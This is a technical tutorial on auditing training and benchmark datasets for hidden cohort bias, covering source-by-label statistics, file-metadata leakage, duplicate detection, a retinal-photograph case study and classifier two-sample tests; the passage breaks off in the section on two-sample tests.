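# Auditing training and benchmark datasets for hidden cohort bias before fitting models

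## What hidden cohort bias is and how it enters a model

The examples in a large machine-learning dataset seldom come from one place. A collection of chest X-rays may combine the archives of several hospitals, and a text dataset may combine several websites or the work of several groups of annotators. A cohort is a group of examples gathered by one procedure, at one place or time, or from one population. Hidden cohort bias is a difference in composition between cohorts that the dataset's description omits and that can distort what a model learns or how scores compare. A dataset audit checks the data themselves for such differences before anyone fits the task model (the model that the dataset exists to train or test) or sees its score.

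Four symbols keep the parts of a dataset apart. X is the input, for instance the pixels of an X-ray. Y is the label, such as "diseased" or "healthy". S is the source, meaning the recorded origin of an example: its hospital, website or original dataset. A stands for the other recorded attributes, such as the patient's age, the scanner model or the year. (Hospitals A and B in the example below are only names.)

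### A worked example with two hospitals

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, 900 of which show disease, and hospital B supplies another 1,000, 100 of which show disease. The pooled dataset looks well balanced because half of its 2,000 images show disease. But a rule that labels every image from A as diseased and every image from B as healthy is correct for 900 images at each hospital, or 90% of the dataset.

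Testing on a random sample of the data, the usual safeguard, does not reveal this problem. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of the images, they have the same mix of hospital and disease as the rest, so the rule scores about 90% again. On new data in which hospital and disease are unrelated and half the images come from each hospital, the rule scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Hospital of origin is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in this dataset but is not what the task is about. A model can detect the hospital without being given its name, because the hospital leaves traces in X, such as the style of the metal letter that marks the patient's left or right side. How much damage the shortcut can do depends on the source–label dependence, which is how well an example's source predicts its label. In the pooled data, the odds of disease are 1 to 1 overall,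 but 9 to 1 for hospital A and 1 to 9 for hospital B.

A model that fits these data well will use the hospital an image came from to predict disease. Let L be how many times more likely the lungs' appearance is in a diseased patient than in a healthy one. If a given appearance has the same L at both hospitals, Bayes' rule gives odds of disease of 9L for an image from A and L/9 for an image from B. An image from B therefore needs an L 81 times as large to get the same prediction. These predictions are the best possible for the pooled dataset, but the same model would produce many false alarms at a third hospital where half the patients are ill and the images happen to resemble A's.

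Only the 100 healthy images from A and the 100 diseased images from B contradict the rule, so only these 200 push the model to use the lungs. If A had supplied only diseased patients and B only healthy ones, a model that read the lungs perfectly and a model that read the hospital markers perfectly would give identical answers on every image, and no test on the pooled data could tell them apart.

Reporting accuracy separately for each hospital would not expose the rule either, since it scores 90% at both. The AUC is more revealing. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. The rule's AUC is 0.90 on the pooled data but exactly 0.5 within each hospital, because it gives every image from the same hospital the same answer.

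### When a difference between cohorts does harm

Cohorts can differ a lot without creating a shortcut. If the two hospitals used different scanners and each supplied 500 diseased and 500 healthy patients, a model could still recognise the hospital, but that would not help it predict disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested this with real X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They built five datasets of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and half from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Every dataset had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split between the hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, which had supplied no training data. When the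 rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia images, so its figures are imprecise (the 0.732 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.645 to 0.819), and the model trained on balanced data may have performed modestly worse there without the test detecting it. The difference between the two designs is still far too large to be explained only by the hospitals' images looking different.

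When cohorts merely differ, the problem is milder, but a model fitted to one may still work less well on another. A model that Zech and colleagues trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai.

Under-representation is a separate problem, because a dataset can have no link between source and label and still contain very few elderly patients, for example. Errors then concentrate in that group, and the average hides them. If the group makes up 2% of a test set and the model fails on half of its members, overall accuracy drops by only one percentage point. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found weaker performance for minority age and sex groups in their study of four large public chest X-ray collections. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for DataEval,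 a software library for checking image datasets, defines "balanced" (labels are independent of recorded factors) and "representative" (conditions are as frequent as in real use) as separate properties.

The two problems need different remedies. Adding patients from the missing group helps with under-representation, but adding another 2,000 images from hospitals A and B in the same proportions would leave the shortcut in place. Under-representation can also create a shortcut. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that excludes patients with a certain second illness only if they don't have the disease of interest. The second illness then appears only in patients who have the disease, so it predicts the label.

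Statisticians classify the changes between training data and later data by the part of the distribution that moves:

- Covariate shift: the inputs P(X) change while P(Y | X) stays the same, as when a clinic begins to see older patients but a given image still means what it meant.
- Label shift: the label frequencies P(Y) change while P(X | Y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer but looks no different.
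- A change in the relation between X and Y, or concept shift: P(Y | X) itself changes, so that the same image now calls for a different label.

The two-hospital example belongs mainly under the last heading. In both the pooled data and the new data, half the images can show disease and half can come from each hospital. But the relationship between hospital and disease can still differ, which changes what a hospital's marker implies about disease. A check that compared only the label totals, or only the hospital totals, would miss this change. Real cohorts tend to mix several shifts. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker than Indiana's, and Zech and colleagues also labelled the Mount Sinai images more liberally, counting pneumonia wherever the radiologist had raised it as a possibility.

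### Misleading comparisons between benchmarks

Dataset composition can also mislead people who compare scores from two benchmarks with different contents, even if they never pool any data. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to find cars using photographs from one collection, PASCAL VOC, and tested it on six collections. They measured average precision, which reflects how well the classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without. It was 35.2% on PASCAL itself, 10.1% on SUN09, a collection of everyday scenes, and 44.2% on Caltech-101, where objects tend to sit alone in the middle of the frame. If one classifier were tested on SUN09 and another on Caltech-101, the datasets alone could produce a fourfold difference in their scores.

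Medical imaging has the same difficulty. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Abdikenov and colleagues whose models reached an AUC of 0.905 on INbreast, a curated set of 115 cases, but at most 0.621 on 5,997 exams from a Canadian screening programme, of which about 1.3% were suspicious. A reader can't tell from these two numbers alone how much of the gap is due to the models and how much to the contents of the datasets.

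### How researchers discovered the problem

Early evidence came from ordinary photographs. In a test called "Name That Dataset", Torralba and Efros trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve popular collections, and it identified the source of new images 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. When the pictures were cropped to show only cars, the classifier still picked the correct one of five datasets 61% of the time, against 20% by chance, partly because side views were common in Caltech-101 and racing cars were common in ImageNet. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* reports that modern networks do far better, with 84.7% accuracy on three much larger collections.

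Torralba and Efros also found that average precision at recognising cars fell from 53.4% to 27.5% when the test images came from a different collection. They suggested several causes: which pictures the collectors chose, how photographers framed them, how annotators understood the categories, and what each dataset included as "not a car". Their experiments established that datasets have recognisable signatures and that models transfer badly between them, but did not show a model using the signature to guess the label.

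In the full data used by Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital in more than 99.9% of images from either place. Their pneumonia model, trained on both hospitals together, reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. As in the two-hospital example, much of the pooled score came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's. Pooling made the reported score far too high, but it did not obviously make the model worse, since its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was the best of the three models compared there.

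The network relied on the metal side markers, but painting over them would not have solved the problem, because the rest of the image also revealed the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A single hospital could also contain more than one cohort. At Mount Sinai, portable X-rays from the wards and the emergency department came from different manufacturers' machines, and a network told them apart without error. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed the visible differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

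In an extreme case from the COVID-19 pandemic, many published detectors had learned from positive images in one collection and negative images in another, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) observed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Models trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish hospital system. To find out what the models had used instead of the lungs, the researchers moved side markers between images. Putting a marker typical of the positive collection into a negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The position of the patient's shoulders also affected the predictions.

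They also considered whether concept shift could explain the gap. The journal figures perhaps showed unusually clear disease, while the Spanish labels rested on laboratory tests and might include patients with normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when they counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Janizek called the separate-collections design "worst-case confounding" in a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), published when the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Janizek explained that techniques for weakening a link between source and label fail when the link is perfect. These techniques need exceptions to the link, such as the 200 images in the two-hospital example, and a perfect link has none.

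Later researchers looked for such faults directly in the datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detector networks that each respond to one image property. Sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Other possible shortcuts in those three collections remain untested.

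*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) repeated the dataset-naming game on large open chest X-ray collections and still found bias. In mammography, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues added cancer cases from two outside collections to Canadian screening data used for training, while all the healthy exams still came from Canada. The AUC on Canadian test images fell from 0.737 to 0.620. A classifier could identify which collection an image came from almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998), even though all the images had been processed identically. The fall would make sense if the model had used an image's source as a shortcut for predicting cancer, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from two other possible causes. The outside cancers were more obvious than those in a screening population, and they displaced Canadian cancers because each training batch held a fixed number of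 positive cases.

### What an audit takes in and what it returns

An audit examines a dataset's inputs, labels, sources and any other recorded attributes. Datasets often record few of these other attributes. Rafferty and Rajan note, for example, that most public chest X-ray datasets do not document exposure settings or image processing.

Knowing how the data were assembled therefore also helps an auditor decide where to look. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) traces label errors in a benchmark of scanned documents to how the benchmark was made. Lawsuits had forced the documents' release, and non-specialists added the category tags afterwards. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) covers 128 time-series datasets in a widely used archive, recording where each series came from, whether the original study posed a classification task, and what the label originally was. Sometimes the label turns out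 to be a detail of the recording, such as its date or the device, which means that, whatever the dataset's name suggests, the task is to recognise the source.

An audit produces a list of possible sources of bias, with some measure of how serious each one is. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) ranks recorded attributes by how informative they are about the label and how easily a model could recover them from the input, and presents the ranking as hypotheses to investigate. For the two hospitals, an audit would report that the hospital alone predicts disease with 90% accuracy and, if a small test model could identify the hospital from the images, it would report that too. It would not determine whether A really treats sicker patients or somebody assembled the collection carelessly, but the shortcut exists in either case. Before training, nobody has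 a good score they would be reluctant to question, and DataEval's documentation recommends running its checks at that stage, especially on data merged from several sources.

Passing an audit does not rule out hidden cohort bias, because an audit can test only the attributes that somebody recorded and the shortcuts that somebody thought to look for. If the Mount Sinai images had been labeled only by hospital, an audit would have missed the difference between the wards and the emergency department. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026), which proposes an acceptance test for mammography datasets, explicitly rejects treating a pass as a certificate of quality. It also says that a failure describes a particular released copy of the data and does not mean its creators were at fault.

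## Counting checks on source, label and file metadata

The quickest checks in a dataset audit only count and compare sources, labels and file headers. An auditor can run them in minutes, often without opening any images, and they catch some of the worst faults in published datasets.

### The source-by-label table

An audit can start with a table that has one row per source and one column per label. For the two hospitals described earlier, it looks like this:

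| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If source and label were unrelated, each cell would hold about its row total times its column total, divided by the number of examples, which is 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 500. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between the actual counts O and these expected counts E, each divided by E:

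χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 4 × 400² / 500 = 1,280

Chance alone would practically never produce a value this large. But chi-squared is a poor measure of how strong the link is, because it grows with the dataset: 200 X-rays in the same proportions would give only 128. Cramér's V removes the effect of size:

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of examples and k is the smaller of the number of sources and the number of labels. V ranges from 0, when source and label are unrelated, to 1, when one determines the other. For the two hospitals, V is √(1,280 / 2,000) = 0.8.

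Mutual information measures the same dependence as the reduction in uncertainty about the label once the source is known. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each label. In the pooled data, half the images show disease, so the entropy is 1 bit. Within either hospital, the split is 90 to 10 and the entropy is 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits. It can't exceed the entropy of the label, so it can also be stated as a share of that entropy. Here, knowing the hospital removes 53% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis.

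CMMD, a Chinese mammography database, shows why an auditor should not rely on accuracy to detect a link between source and label. According to *Label leakage through file headers*, the first of its two parts contains 563 malignant and 544 benign breasts, and the second contains 753 malignant and 12 benign. These counts give a V of 0.51 and a mutual information of 0.24 bits. But "malignant" is the more common label in both parts, so it is always the best guess, and it is right 70.3% of the time with or without the source. An audit that looked only for a gain in accuracy would miss the link. Ranking every breast in the second part above every breast in the first gives an AUC of 0.775, which does reveal it.

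Cramér's V can also understate or overstate the link between source and label. Suppose two sources supply 5,000 images each, and all 100 images of a rare disease come from the second. V is only 0.10, but a model that can tell the sources apart can rule out the disease in every image from the first, which alone gives an AUC of 0.75. V can be too high when there are many small sources. If 500 annotators each label four examples as positive or negative at random, V is about 0.5, because four random labels are often split unevenly. Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing V each time shows whether the real value is higher than chance would produce. It also helps to check the table itself for empty or nearly empty cells.

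### Comparing cohorts on other attributes

For a numerical attribute such as age, the standardised mean difference (SMD) expresses the gap between two cohorts' averages in units of their typical spread:

SMD = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √( (s₁² + s₂²) / 2 )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. For a yes-or-no attribute, p(1 − p) replaces s², where p is the share of the cohort with the attribute.

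The standardized mean difference (SMD) comes from medical statistics, where researchers use it to check whether treated patients resemble untreated ones. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) compared 3,049 heart-attack patients who left hospital with a statin prescription to 6,055 who left without one. The average age was 63.4 in the first group and 68.1 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 13 years in both, so the SMD was 0.355.

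There is no agreed limit on the SMD. Austin reports that some researchers take 0.1 as a sign of meaningful imbalance, and suggests that the limit should depend on how well the attribute predicts the outcome. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, gives a looser limit of 0.25 for cases where a regression will correct the remaining differences. She adds that the ratio of the two variances should lie between 0.5 and 2, which matters because the SMD compares only averages. A hospital that treats children and the elderly can have the same average age as one that treats only the middle-aged. The 0.1 limit is still used, for example by Young and Dillon (2026) on a randomised trial of a Windows feature in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*. *Objective study validity diagnostics* calls it an informal cut-point from a time when studies adjusted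 for small sets of hand-picked attributes, and leaves open whether it suits very large sets.

Many researchers test for a statistically significant difference instead. According to *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics*, which covered 894 medical papers, such tests were the most common check of balance despite widespread advice against them. But a p-value depends on the sample size as well as the imbalance. An SMD of 0.1 gives a p-value of about 0.48 with 100 examples in each cohort and one far below a billionth with 10,000 in each. In Austin's data, average blood sodium was 138.9 in one group and 139.2 in the other, an SMD of only 0.079, yet p was below 0.001. A large imbalance in a small sample, on the other hand, may not reach significance, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025).

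Stuart gives an example where randomly discarding patients appeared to improve balance because the test lost power. Stuart also reports a dissenting view that significance tests are acceptable because a smaller sample weakens the later analysis as well. That defence has little force for training data, because the size of the difference in the examples the model will learn from matters, not whether the difference would reappear in a wider population.

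Small samples affect the SMD too. Austin shows that when two cohorts of n examples each come from the same population, the SMD varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/n). With 100 examples each, that is 0.14, so two random samples from one hospital would break the 0.1 rule on a given attribute about half the time. Keeping chance differences below 0.1 in 95% of cases takes about 770 examples per cohort. Simulations in *Measuring covariate balance in weighted propensity score analyses by the weighted z-difference* (2022) led to the same warning. In *Evaluating large-scale propensity score adjustment when sample size is small*, comparisons at sites with 4,000 patients or fewer always failed a rule that every attribute's SMD must stay below 0.1. Counting only the attributes whose SMD was significantly above 0.1 reduced the number of failures for most comparisons. An auditor with small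 cohorts can do the same, or report each SMD next to the range that chance would produce.

Hospitals can differ without creating a shortcut, so an auditor looking for shortcuts can compute the SMD between diseased and healthy examples instead of between hospitals.

### Rules that read a single column

A file also carries attributes that nobody meant as data, such as its width, size in bytes, date and place in a list. An auditor can test how well a simple rule predicts the label from these attributes, one at a time or a few together. *Label leakage through file headers* reports such a test on six public mammography datasets, using a small off-the-shelf classifier. Its authors work for a company that develops mammography screening software, and two of them have applied for a patent on checks of this kind. They recommend stopping to investigate if an attribute that should carry no medical information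 reaches an AUC of 0.60, which corresponds to an SMD of about 0.36 for a normally distributed attribute.

In KAU-BCMD, a Saudi collection, none of the 126 suspicious images had the same dimensions as any of the 1,865 negative ones. Image dimensions alone predicted the label with an AUC of 1.0000 in the researchers' own copy and 0.979 in a public one. The most likely explanation is that the two classes were exported or cropped separately, though the researchers did not see how the files were made. After every image was resized to 224 × 224 pixels, four texture and contrast statistics still predicted the label with an AUC of about 0.85 in both copies.

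Image networks normally receive resized pixels without the file header, so a rule that predicts the label from image width shows that the label is linked to how the file was made, but not that a network will use the link. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) offers evidence that networks can pick up traces of how a file was made. The researchers trained a standard ResNet50 network on versions of the ImageNet photo collection in which the JPEG compression settings depended on the object class to varying degrees. The stronger the dependence, the more sensitive the network's predictions were to the settings. The network also encoded the settings more strongly when whole classes had their own settings than when only a fraction of the images in each class did.

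In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) gave a small model only the file size, dimensions, colour mode and JPEG settings of images in a popular collection of brain scans. The model distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.959, compared with 0.967 for a ResNet-50 given the scans themselves. The collection had taken its tumour-free images from one source and its tumour images from others. On a chest X-ray dataset used for comparison, a model using the same file attributes scored 0.992 when the researchers trained and tested it within the official training files, but 0.496, or chance, on the official test files. An audit that tried only one of these arrangements would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

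Identifiers should also be checked. The mammography researchers dropped the nearly all-malignant second part of CMMD, and the remaining part passed their tests of dimensions and texture. But the serial number in the patient identifier still predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.9926. The records ran in long blocks of one diagnosis, with no malignant cases in three consecutive tenths of the list and only malignant cases in a later tenth. Ranking patients by serial number would have given an AUC of only about 0.64 because malignant and benign blocks alternate, so the check needed a classifier that can pick out ranges. A network given only pixels has no access to the serial number, but it could still benefit if something visible changed along the list, such as the scanner or the period. The researchers did not test this. Dates should be checked too, especially when different classes arrived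 in different years.

Whether a value is missing can also predict the label. *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs* describes a dataset of 186 patients with a type of knee fracture. CT images were available for only 150 of them. Whether a patient had a CT image was strongly associated with the class of fracture, perhaps because doctors order more scans for some fractures than for others.

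A column can predict the label for legitimate reasons. Age alone reached an AUC of 0.683 on CMMD, and the researchers reported it but did not let it stop the study, since older patients do have more cancer. A model trained on CMMD has to beat that figure before anyone can conclude that it uses information from the image. When a result is near the threshold, whether it passes can depend on how the data are split. In CBIS-DDSM, a collection of digitised film mammograms, image dimensions gave an average AUC of 0.654 over repeated random splits, which fails, but 0.588 and 0.563 on the two official test sets, which passes. The researchers decided to go by the average only after seeing the results.

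### Duplicates and shared patients

Copies of one image can end up in both the training and test data, or in two datasets treated as independent. Comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from each file's contents, reveals exact copies. In SARTAJ, another brain-scan collection, Vangala and colleagues found that 88 of the 394 official test images were byte-for-byte identical to a training image. They also found that 82.9% of SARTAJ was present in the larger collection they had tested, so using SARTAJ as an outside test for a model trained on that collection mostly tests the model on its training images.

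Resized or re-saved copies are harder to find. The usual tool is a perceptual hash, a code that stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly. It can fail badly on medical scans because images of the same body part look alike. With a common setting, it flagged 93% of the test images in the chest X-ray dataset, where more exact checks found no duplicates. Vangala and colleagues instead shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels and counted two images as copies if their pixel values correlated at 0.98 or higher. This method flagged none of the chest X-rays and 460 of the 1,600 test images in the larger brain collection. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* describes a search that also compares each image with rotated and mirrored versions of the others. The researchers inspected 130 accepted pairs and 40 rejected pairs by eye to see how often the method was right.

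A model can learn to recognise a patient from different images of the same person, even if the dataset has no duplicate images. The brain collections come without patient identifiers, so Vangala and colleagues matched the images to an earlier release that had them. That release contained 3,064 images from only 233 patients. Of the 201 test images they could trace in the larger collection, 192 had another image of the same patient in the training data. Whether the other 1,399 test images also share patients with the training data is unknown. Combining datasets can also introduce patient overlap. CBIS-DDSM has separate official splits for masses and calcifications. Neither split has patients in both training and test data, but merging the two puts 31 patients in both.

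When Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 copied images from the test set, the balanced accuracy of nine networks rose by 0.009 on average rather than falling. The networks may not have memorised individual images, or the copied images may have been harder than the rest. The researchers checked this with two models that had never trained on the collection, but the copied images were easier for one and harder for the other. The stable score did not mean that the dataset was sound, because file attributes were still linked to tumours after the duplicates were removed.

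### An audit of 11,223 retinal photographs

In *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, Alutaibi and Alazmi (2026) report a conventional comparison of networks and the audit that overturned it. They pooled retinal photographs from three public datasets, ODIR-5K from China and RFMiD and APTOS 2019 from India. Each photograph had one of seven labels. Diabetic retinopathy made up 62.5% of the pool, normal eyes 25.6%, and five other diseases the rest. They removed identical files and confirmed that no file appeared in two splits. Of the five networks they trained, the small EfficientNet-B3 had the highest accuracy, at 95.5%. It beat RETFound, a much larger network pretrained on 1.6 million retinal photographs.

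The audit found that the photographs of diabetic retinopathy were 1,024 pixels wide and nearly all the others were 512. Labelling an image as diabetic retinopathy only if it was 1,024 pixels wide gave the right answer for 11,221 of the 11,223 images, or 99.98%. All five networks had a recall of 1.0000 for the disease, meaning that they missed no cases. Five networks of different designs are unlikely to all detect a subtle disease perfectly, but they could easily all use a cue this strong. On the full seven-label task, a rule that answered "diabetic retinopathy" for wide images and "normal" for the rest would score about 88%. The best network scored about seven points higher, which may reflect real signs of disease or other differences between the datasets.

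Alutaibi and Alazmi report a Cramér's V of 0.9996 between source and label, which is consistent with a two-by-two table of image width against the presence of diabetic retinopathy. A full table of three sources and seven labels could give a V as low as 0.71 with an equally strong shortcut, if the two sources without wide images had the same mix of diseases. A reported V is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which table it describes. The paper also traces the wide images to APTOS alone and lists 3,662 APTOS training images, which is hard to reconcile with the 7,012 photographs of diabetic retinopathy in the pool.

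The audit became a gate of four probes, which a dataset has to pass before anyone trains a model on it:

| Probe | Pass mark | Pooled cohort | Rebuilt cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose two eyes have different labels | At least 5% | 0% of 1,965 | 17.1% of 2,603 |
| Stored image widths | Exactly one | 1,024 and 512 pixels | One, in the first 400 images |
| Label predicted from colour and framing | At most 15 points above chance | 23.8 points above | 8.2 points above |
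| Number of sources | Exactly one | Three | One |

The gate came after the first analysis, so the pooled cohort was not an independent test of whether its pass marks are well chosen.

The first probe counts the patients whose two eyes have different labels. Eye diseases often affect one eye more than the other, so a cohort in which every patient has the same label for both eyes is suspicious. ODIR-5K provides a set of diagnoses for each patient and a separate text description of each eye. The first analysis applied the patient's diagnoses to both eyes, which labelled some healthy eyes as diseased. When Alutaibi and Alazmi used the descriptions of the individual eyes instead, 444 of 2,603 patients had different labels for the left and right eyes.

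For the third probe, they shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and computed 22 numbers describing colour and framing, such as the average of each colour and the share of pixels that were not black. A small model given only these numbers identified the source dataset with a balanced accuracy of 96.95%, against 33.3% by chance. Its balanced accuracy for the label was 38.1%, against 14.3% by chance. Resizing had removed the difference in width but left many other traces of the source.

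The pass mark for this probe is lenient. A cue that identified one of seven labels perfectly but carried no information about the other six would raise balanced accuracy to 28.6%, which is 14.3 points above chance, and the dataset would still pass. The width shortcut in this cohort was such a cue. The pooled data failed the probe only because colour and framing also carried information about other labels.

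Alutaibi and Alazmi rebuilt the cohort from ODIR-5K alone and used RFMiD only as an outside test. They kept eyes with exactly one of the seven labels, which left 5,911 of 7,000, and put both eyes of each patient in the same split. They describe leakage from source to label as "structurally impossible" in a cohort with one source. That is true of leakage across the three datasets, but ODIR-5K's images came from several hospitals and three makes of camera. If one disease was more common in images from some hospitals or cameras, a model could still use those differences as a shortcut, and counting datasets would not reveal it. The paper includes no analysis by camera. The uniform image width is also weak evidence that the shortcut is gone, because the rebuild gave all images a common size and the probe covered only 400 of them.

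The remaining 8.2 points above chance are unexplained. They could have come from such differences, although Alutaibi and Alazmi rule out provenance as a cause. Some diseases change the colour of the retina, so part of the signal may be genuine. The yellowing caused by cataracts is an unlikely explanation, because only 12% of cataracts could be identified from the colour numbers, which is less than chance. The 8.2-point figure comes from a single random sample of 2,200 eyes and has no margin of error.

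On the rebuilt cohort, the averaged predictions of nine networks had a mean AUC of 0.930 across the seven labels, and recall for diabetic retinopathy was 0.803. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 0.686, compared with 0.951 for the best network before. This difference does not show a loss of performance, because the scores were calculated differently and the labels and cohorts also changed. The old score weighted each label by how common it was, in a cohort dominated by diabetic retinopathy, while the new one weights all seven equally, including a disease with only 15 test images. On RFMiD the AUC was 0.978, but that dataset covers only four of the seven labels, and the AUC for the same four on ODIR-5K was 0.942.

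The ranking of the networks also no longer held. EfficientNet-B3 had previously beaten ViT-Base/16, a transformer network, but the difference in AUC between EfficientNet-B3 and ViT-Base/16 was now −0.012, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.014. Only 2 of the 36 pairwise differences in AUC remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Besides the change in the confound, the later analysis also repaired a software fault that had silently discarded part of RETFound's pretraining, though RETFound still had the lowest AUC after the repair.

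Alutaibi and Alazmi also fault their original significance tests for treating overlapping training sets as independent. Correcting this reduces two of the t-statistics from 9.2 and 8.4 to about 6.1 and 5.6, still well above the 2.78 required for significance, although they write that the correction alone would make those two differences non-significant. The better reason to discard the old ranking is that all those tests used the confounded data. The new result does not show that the networks are equally good, because the rebuilt test set could reliably detect only F1 differences of about 0.034 or more, and the original gaps, measured with a different version of F1, were all smaller.

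Attention maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced a network's prediction, had not revealed the shortcut. In the first analysis they highlighted blood vessels, deposits and other features that an eye doctor would examine, and Alutaibi and Alazmi had taken this as a sign that the networks were using real symptoms. The maps from the rebuilt cohort also look plausible, but because plausible maps had misled them before, they do not offer these as evidence that the shortcut is gone.

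## Testing whether two cohorts can be told apart

Counts and file headers show only recorded differences. To compare the images or texts themselves, an auditor can train a source classifier, a model that predicts which cohort an example came from. If it predicts better than chance on examples outside its training data, the cohorts differ in some way that a model can detect.

### The classifier two-sample test

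A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could have come from the same distribution. Older tests of this kind mostly compare one number at a time, such as age. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied a version that also handles images and text, because the classifier learns which features to compare. It has five steps:

1. Take the same number of examples from each cohort and label each one with its cohort, 0 or 1. The task label plays no part.
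2. Shuffle the examples and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the cohort.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If the two cohorts have the same distribution, nothing in an example reveals its cohort and every prediction amounts to a coin toss. The accuracy on n test examples then has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n), and for large n it is roughly normally distributed. The number of standard deviations above chance is therefore

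z = (accuracy − 1/2) / √(1/(4n)) = 2√n × (accuracy − 1/2)

By chance alone, z exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time.

The formula assumes equally sized cohorts and independent test examples. If hospital A supplies 90% of the images, a classifier that always predicts "A" is right 90% of the time, so an auditor should sample the cohorts equally or use balanced accuracy. All images of one patient should also stay on the same side of the train/test split.

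A good way to catch such mistakes is to split a single cohort at random into pretend cohorts and run the whole procedure on them. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* describes this control with three random samples from one photo collection. With 1,000 images per sample, the network memorised which sample every training image belonged to, but it classified only about 33% of new images correctly, the rate expected from guessing among three samples.

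An accuracy near chance is weaker evidence than an accuracy well above it. The cohorts may be alike, but the classifier may also be too simple, or the data too few. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out a trade-off here, since a more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test. They also give a formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. For a 5% false-alarm rate it is

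power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 1/2 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.53 would pass the test only about 60% of the time with 1,000 test examples. Raising that to 90% takes about 2,400.

### Why accuracy matters more than significance

The accuracy of a source classifier also puts a floor under the size of the difference. Let R be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to cohort A, and let P_A(R) and P_B(R) be the shares of each cohort that fall in R. With cohorts of equal size,

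accuracy = ½ P_A(R) + ½ (1 − P_B(R))

and so 2 × accuracy − 1 = P_A(R) − P_B(R). The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap of this kind over all possible sets R. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, and it equals the share of one cohort that would have to change to match the other. One classifier tries only one set R, so 2 × accuracy − 1 can't exceed the total variation distance. A better classifier may show that the distance is larger.

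Two cases show why this number belongs in an audit report next to the p-value:

| Accuracy | Test examples | z | p-value | 2 × accuracy − 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1,000 | 1.90 | 0.029 | 0.06 | −0.002 to 0.122 |
| 0.505 | 100,000 | 3.16 | 0.0008 | 0.01 | 0.004 to 0.016 |

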